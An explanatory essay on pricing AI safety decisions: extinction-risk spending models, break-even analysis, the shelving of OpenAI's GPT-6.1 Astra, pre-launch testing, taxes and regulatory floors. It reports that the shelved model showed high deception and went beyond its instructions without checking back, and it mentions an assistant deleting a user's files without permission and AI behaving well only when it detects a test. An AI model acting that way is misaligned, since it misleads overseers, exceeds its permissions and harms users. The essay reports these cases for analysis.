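The VSL is also far above the cost of saving a life through the best global health charities. The charity evaluator GiveWell has put that cost at around $5,000 for programmes such as malaria prevention. At that cost, a donor could save about 2,000 people with $10 million.

How effective safety spending has to be depends greatly on the choice of benchmark. Spending one percent of US GDP each year for ten years comes to about $8,500 per American, or about $350 for each of the world's 8 billion people.

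- At $10 million per life, counting only Americans, the spending is worthwhile if it lowers the probability of extinction by 0.085 percentage points.
- To save lives as cheaply as the best charities, counting everyone in the world, it would have to lower the probability by about 7 points.

The VSL can help us judge whether Americans would rather have the safety than the other things they could buy with the money, and the charity figure can help us judge whether someone who wants to save as many lives as possible could do better elsewhere. But charities couldn't keep saving lives for $5,000 each if they received an extra $285 billion a year, so the charity comparison is more relevant to small budgets. A $100 million safety programme would match the charities if it cut the probability of extinction by about 2.5 in a million. A programme could well achieve that, though nobody can measure such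 a small change.

### Acting on guesses

All these calculations need a probability of extinction, which nobody has the data to estimate. In the 2023 paper, Jones calls his values of 1 and 2 percent a year "completely made up". The survey of AI researchers records opinions, and "existential risk" can include disasters that some people survive. There is even less evidence about how much risk a given amount of spending would remove. Even drawing that number at random between 0 and 99 percent assumes that a year's GDP would, on average, remove half of the removable risk.

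Jones accepts that the risk is uncertain, but thinks the problem is worth considering because experts take it seriously. Someone who thinks risks of 1 percent and 10 percent are equally likely can act on the average, 5.5 percent, at which recommended spending in the corrected 2025 model is about 9 percent of GDP a year. But recommended spending is zero at a 1 percent risk and 15.8 percent of GDP at a 10 percent risk, so the result depends mostly on the assumed risk.

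### People who are not yet born

Bostrom leaves future generations out, and so does Jones's main calculation. When Jones adds them, he counts only as many future people as are alive now and values each of their lives at twice an average American's remaining life. Even this limited concern raises the corrected recommendation for a 1 percent risk from zero to about 5 percent of GDP.

Giving the future more weight, by lowering the discount rate, can either reduce or increase the acceptable risk. In the 2023 model with γ = 2 and unlimited consumption, it cuts the acceptable risk from 7.1 to 3.1 percent. But if AI also halves the death rate, the same change raises the acceptable risk from 30 to 91 percent. The model keeps the birth rate fixed, so fewer deaths make the population grow faster forever, and it counts all the extra people as a benefit of AI.

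Jones gives a simpler example without that growth. The same number of people are born every year, nobody discounts the future, and AI doubles how long each person lives. Someone who wants as many life-years as possible would accept up to a 50 percent risk of extinction, but someone who wants as many people as possible to be born would accept none, because AI adds no births and extinction would prevent all later ones.

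## How can a decision be made when some effects have no agreed price?

To decide whether to hold back one model, people need to know what holding it back would change, not what AI is worth in total. The change is often easier to estimate than the total, even when people disagree about the price of a life or the chance of a disaster.

### The model that OpenAI shelved

OpenAI planned to launch a model called GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026, but confirmed on 28 September that it would not. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said this was because the model showed high levels of deception and went beyond its instructions without checking back (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*).

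Users kept the AI they already had. OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Astra earlier in September, as Gangwar (2026) notes in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, and the new model promised a major improvement on it, especially for tasks done without human help. In mid-November OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra, which Zvi Mowshowitz covered in his newsletter *AI #195* (2026). So users waited roughly two to six weeks for a better model, and the cost of the wait was:

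cost of the delay = users × extra value per month × months + lasting effects

The extra value is how much more GPT-6.1 Astra is worth to a person than the best model they could already use, from OpenAI or a rival. Only one of the four terms is even roughly known.

| Term | What we know |
|---|---|
| Users | Not how many people would have switched to the new model |
| Extra value per month | Very little, since surveys ask about losing all AI tools and not about missing an upgrade |
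| Months | About 0.5 to 1.5 |
| Lasting effects | Not whether later models will also arrive later |

If 50 million people would each have gained $5 a month, the delay of a month and a half cost them $375 million. An analyst who instead took a month and a half of the $183 billion a year that Americans gain from all AI tools would get about $23 billion, some 60 times as much.

Lasting effects could outweigh those of the first few weeks. If a new model arrived every three months and each raised a user's benefit by another $5 a month, a six-week delay to the whole series would cost each user $7.50 every three months, or $30 a year, for as long as the series stayed behind. But cancelling GPT-6.1 may have freed staff and chips that brought GPT-6.2 forward, in which case the lasting effect was a gain.

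The calculation should leave out the money OpenAI had already spent on GPT-6.1 Astra, because the company could not get it back either way. It should subtract from the extra value any harm caused by the model's faults, such as a user's files being deleted when the assistant acts without permission.

### Working backwards from the cost

The harm that the delay prevented is harder to estimate than its cost. Break-even analysis gets round this by working out how much harm a measure would have to prevent to be worthwhile:

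break-even fall in probability = cost of the measure ÷ harm if the accident happens

The analyst then asks whether the measure could plausibly do that much. Jones, by contrast, had to assume how effective safety spending is before he could recommend a share of GDP to spend on it.

In 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed Windows computers around the world, and technicians had to repair them by hand. RAND, an American research organisation, cites estimates of more than $5 billion in losses for US firms and about $13 billion worldwide. The table shows how much the six-week delay would have to lower the probability of an accident of that size, or of a much larger one.

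| Extra value per user per month | Cost of the delay | Break-even for a $13 billion accident | Break-even for a $100 billion accident |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 | $75 million | 0.6 points | 0.08 points |
| $5 | $375 million | 2.9 points | 0.4 points |
| $20 | $1.5 billion | 11.5 points | 1.5 points |
| Value of all AI tools, used by mistake | $23 billion | Impossible | 23 points |

With the mistaken figure in the last row, it would make sense to launch a model that was certain to cause another CrowdStrike.

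A fall of 2.9 points seems too large to attribute to a single model. If computer failures on CrowdStrike's scale happen about once every ten years from all causes, the chance of one in any six weeks is about 1.2 percent, and GPT-6.1 Astra would have had to more than triple it. The 0.4 points for the larger accident are harder to dismiss, though there is no ten-year record of $100 billion AI accidents to compare them with.

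The fall in probability also has to be measured as a difference, because the model OpenAI released in November, GPT-6.2 Astra, carries some risk of its own. If it had the same faults as its predecessor, shelving the predecessor would only have postponed an accident.

RAND's *Valuing and Assessing Prevention and Preparedness for Potential Artificial Intelligence Disasters* (Jackson and Frelinger, 2025) proposes this kind of reasoning for AI disasters ranging from industrial accidents to extinction. RAND describes its subject as "what must be true" for the benefits of prevention, mitigation and response to justify the costs.

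The method works much better for some sizes of disaster than for others. Take an invented $10 billion programme of safety research:

| Disaster | Harm | Break-even fall in probability |
|---|---|---|
| Another CrowdStrike | $13 billion | 77 points |
| A very large accident | $1 trillion | 1 point |
| Extinction, counting only Americans at $10 million each | $3,400 trillion | 0.0003 points |

Hardly anyone would expect the programme to achieve the first of these. The last is about three in a million, which is too small to measure. Almost any proposal would pass, so the extinction figure can't help a government choose between two ways to spend the same $10 billion. The figure also depends on the programme reducing risk at all. The research might raise the risk instead, perhaps by making AI more capable. If it is 60 percent likely to lower the risk and 40 percent likely to raise it by the same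 amount, the expected fall is only a fifth of that amount.

### Where the size of the harm comes from

Break-even analysis still needs a figure for the harm. Carpenter (2026), in *We Don’t Need to Wait for an AI Disaster*, argues that the US government could get one as it does for terrorism. The government has for years required insurers to price hypothetical attacks, and it could run the same exercise for the most severe AI risks.

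An insurer can price a specified scenario, such as an AI agent shutting down a payment system for three days. But a list of scenarios can't include a disaster nobody has thought of, so the total would probably be too low even if every price were right. RAND recalls fears after the attacks of 11 September 2001 that insurers would stop covering terrorism because they couldn't predict the form or size of future attacks, and it sees similar uncertainty about AI.

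Smaller accidents also matter because they reduce the benefits of AI. In one of RAND's scenarios, the winner of a race to advanced AI keeps losing more from accidents than it gains from the technology. A runner-up that is slightly better at containing accidents eventually does better, although it first has to repair the damage it suffered from the winner's accidents.

RAND's suggestions for containing accidents include limiting how many orders an AI agent can place in an hour and keeping manual back-up systems for infrastructure that relies on AI. These measures slow work down or cost money to maintain, so a company could do its own break-even calculation for each. But it would probably leave out its customers' losses, which made CrowdStrike's mistake so expensive. It may also expect other firms' AI to disrupt it however careful it is, which lowers the return on being careful. For both reasons,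 companies are likely to spend too little on these measures.

### Testing first, then deciding

Sometimes decision-makers can find out more about the harm before deciding. In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2023) model a company that chooses how far an AI system departs from existing technology. A bigger departure is more useful, but its side effects are more uncertain. Some side effects hurt the user, who can avoid them by not buying. Others hurt everyone and get worse as more people use the system.

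In the model, a system can miss what people want in either direction, and the harm is the square of the miss. The average miss is zero, so the expected harm equals the variance, and more uncertainty always means more expected harm. Without a test, the company launches if

u − σᵢ² ≥ σₑ²

Here u is the value of the system to a user, σᵢ² is the expected harm to that user, and σₑ² is the expected harm that each user's choice does to the company. The left-hand side is also the price, since the company is a monopolist and charges the most that users will pay. The company doesn't count the same harm to everyone else, so it launches some systems that make society worse off.

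A trial with a small group replaces these guesses with better estimates. This is valuable if, for example, a system would bring $10 billion in benefits and is equally likely to cause $2 billion or $22 billion in total harm.

| Policy | Expected gain, before the cost of testing |
|---|---|
| Launch without a test | −$2 billion |
| Never launch | 0 |
| Test that is always right, launch if harm looks low | +$4 billion |
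| Test that is right 80 percent of the time, launch if harm looks low | +$2 billion |

It would be worth spending up to $4 billion here on a perfect test, including the cost of any delay it causes, because the company would act on the result. If the company were going to launch whatever the test found, the test would be worth nothing. OpenAI's internal tests of GPT-6.1 Astra were useful in this sense because the results led the company to stop a planned launch.

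The value of testing in the model depends on two assumptions that may not hold for AI: that the company can withdraw the system after the trial without lasting effects, and that a small trial reveals something about harm at full scale. The second assumption would fail if an AI system behaved well whenever it detected a test, or if a harm, such as political polarisation, appeared only when millions of people used the system.

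Whether to wait also depends on how people learn about the harms. Guerreiro and colleagues contrast two other models. In one, by Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman, information about a possible disaster arrives whether or not anyone uses the technology, which is a reason to delay. In Joshua Gans's model, people learn about the harms by using AI, so faster adoption may be better, especially if it can be reversed. A trial with few users is a compromise between delay and fast adoption.

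### Why not just tax the harm?

Economists' usual remedy for an externality is a Pigouvian tax, which charges a company for the harm it does to others. In principle, the company would then weigh that harm against its profit, and no regulator would have to approve anything. Guerreiro and colleagues find that such a tax works in theory but is hard to apply to AI.

A tax on harm that has already happened fails when the company can't pay. Suppose an AI system would earn $0.5 billion and has a 1 percent chance of doing $100 billion of damage. The expected damage is $1 billion, so society is better off without the system. But if the company can lose at most $20 billion before it goes bankrupt, it expects to pay only $0.2 billion, so it launches the system.

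Charging the expected $1 billion at launch would solve that problem. But a regulator would have to know the expected harm for every design the company might choose, and the company may honestly disagree with the regulator's estimates. The right tax then depends on what the company believes, which it has reason to hide. Guerreiro and colleagues find that the company would pretend to be pessimistic about the harm, presumably because a company that expects to suffer from the harm itself already has a reason to hold back and so needs a smaller tax.

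They therefore study a simpler policy, in which the company runs a trial and a regulator then approves or rejects the launch. This policy lets society use systems that turn out to be safe enough, but it doesn't make companies choose the best design. For example, a cautious design might be worth $9 billion to customers and cost outsiders $1 billion, while an ambitious one is worth $10 billion and costs outsiders $9 billion. The company earns more from the ambitious design, so it builds that one. The regulator can then choose only between a net gain of $1 billion and nothing, so it approves the launch, even though the cautious design would have been $7 billion better.

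The regulator could threaten to reject ambitious designs, but it would have no reason to carry out the threat once the company had built one. Guerreiro and colleagues consider only policies that are "time-consistent", meaning that the regulator would still want to follow them when the time came to act. Testing reduces the uncertainty, but it doesn't settle which prices to use, because the regulator still has to compare benefits with harms in some common unit.

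### What US agencies do without a price

The White House's Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs reviews the cost-benefit analyses that federal agencies write for major rules. One might expect this review to work against rules for advanced AI, because the cost of slowing AI down looks fairly easy to put in dollars, while the benefit of avoiding a disaster is harder to price.

A missing price rarely stops an agency from issuing a rule. Many analyses describe the main effects in a few pages of prose. Agencies withdraw only about 6 percent of the rules that the office reviews, and a president's desire for a strict rule usually matters more than the analysis. For effects that an agency can't quantify, the 2003 version of Circular A-4, which is in force again, suggests a form of break-even analysis.

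Courts have been fairly lenient too. They can strike down a rule if the agency's reasoning is "arbitrary and capricious", but an agency that gives a sensible reason for each choice in its analysis usually satisfies them. Cass Sunstein, who used to run the review office, has suggested that a $600 million rule to prevent a financial crisis would survive even if the agency put no figure on its benefits. About 30 percent of challenged rules fail in court, but most challenges concern procedure rather than the substance of the cost-benefit analysis.

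This may be changing. In 2024 the Supreme Court ended the doctrine that courts should defer to agencies' reasonable readings of unclear laws, and judges may also become stricter about the analysis. A cap on the total cost of new rules, like the one the first Trump administration imposed, could be a more direct obstacle because it limits costs regardless of benefits.

The leniency has a drawback. Agencies often write the analysis after they have settled on the rule, and a few vague pages do little to help reviewers improve it. An AI rule with no agreed price for its benefits would probably get through, but the analysis wouldn't do much to show whether the rule was good.

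### Floors and dashboards

Some people think it is a mistake to look for a single total, because it doesn't show who gains and who loses. The British practice of reporting weighted and unweighted totals side by side is a modest step away from a single total. A dashboard would go further, listing health, income, security and other effects separately and leaving the decision-maker to weigh them.

*A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (Ruan, 2026) combines a dashboard with floors, for an economy in which AI can do a large share of all valuable cognitive work. It defines value as a lasting contribution to the ability of people and communities to flourish, compared with what would have happened otherwise. Value has several dimensions, including health, relationships, control over one's own life, and the state of the planet. Price, profit and GDP remain useful as partial evidence. At critical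 thresholds the account is "non-compensatory", so a gain in one dimension can't make up for falling below the floor in another.

One of Ruan's reasons applies particularly to AI. Willingness to pay is evidence of welfare if people's wants are their own, but an AI system can persuade people and shape what they want while it serves them. A company could then raise measured benefits by creating wants that only its product satisfies. Adding up what people would pay would count this as a gain, but a separate measure of whether people still direct their own lives might reveal the problem.

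Ruan avoids equations and leaves numerical calibration for later, arguing that the ethical choices should come first. That order is reasonable, but the companion framework, Return on Flourishing, compares the change in flourishing with the resources used to produce it. If an AI tool improved health and weakened friendships, the framework would need either several separate returns or a way to weigh health against friendship.

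### The rates that remain

Defenders of a single total reply that dashboards and floors contain prices as well, and that nobody gets to see them. Suppose a regulator considers two delays, looks at a dashboard for each, and decides by judgement:

| Delay | Cost to users | Fall in the chance of a major accident | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot | $500 million | 0.1 points | Approve |
| Coding agent | $100 million | 1 point | Reject |

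In the first case the regulator paid for safety at a rate of $5 billion per point, and in the second it refused to pay $100 million for a whole point. Reversing both decisions would save users $400 million and lower the risk by another 0.9 points. If the two accidents are equally bad, it is hard to justify the original decisions. The regulator would have noticed the inconsistency if it had stated a price per point of risk.

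Floors also contain a hidden rate of exchange between effects, but of a different kind. Gan studies a regulator that minimizes the risk of catastrophe without letting customers lose more than a fixed amount of AI services. The regulator uses no dollar values. But if letting customers lose slightly more would cut the risk by another percentage point, a regulator that keeps the limit has decided that the reduction isn't worth the extra loss. The rate also depends on the initial risk. In Gan's model, the same sacrifice by customers reduces the risk less than half as much when it starts at 25 percent as when it starts at 75 percent.

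Gan also cites a proposal by the AI Futures Project for a ceiling on risk in each month. A ceiling instead fixes the risk and lets the cost vary. No benefit can justify a risk above the ceiling, and any risk below it is ignored unless another rule covers it. With a ceiling of 1 percent per model, a regulator would block a model that cured a common cancer if its risk were 1.1 percent, but would allow a trivial model with a risk of 0.9 percent. A company could also split a product with a 1.2 percent risk into two models with risks of 0.6 percent each, and both would pass.

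Someone also has to choose the level, and that choice can involve the same kind of trade the rule is meant to prevent. A regulator that settles on 1 percent because 0.1 percent would block too many useful models has traded safety against usefulness.

This reply is a strong objection to the claim that floors avoid trade-offs, but it doesn't show that floors are a bad idea. A refusal doesn't always imply a price. Someone who won't sell a friend's secrets for $1 million may not have a higher figure in mind, and a government can likewise refuse to let a company knowingly kill someone for profit. It can't refuse every risk of death, because it would then have to ban cars and most medicines along with AI. So a floor can rule out some deliberate acts absolutely, but it has to allow some risk of death.

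Floors also have a practical advantage when estimates are unreliable. A company that wants to launch can usually find an optimistic estimate of the benefits, and if benefits and risks are combined in a single total, that estimate can outweigh any amount of risk. A fixed limit on risk reduces the damage from such errors, although the company may dispute the risk estimate instead.

A regulator that sets floors and a company that decides by judgement can both still work out the rates their decisions imply. If shelving GPT-6.1 Astra cost users $375 million and lowered the chance of a serious accident by one percentage point, the decision was justified only if avoiding that accident was worth at least $37.5 billion. People who disagree about the decision could then argue about whether that figure is too high.
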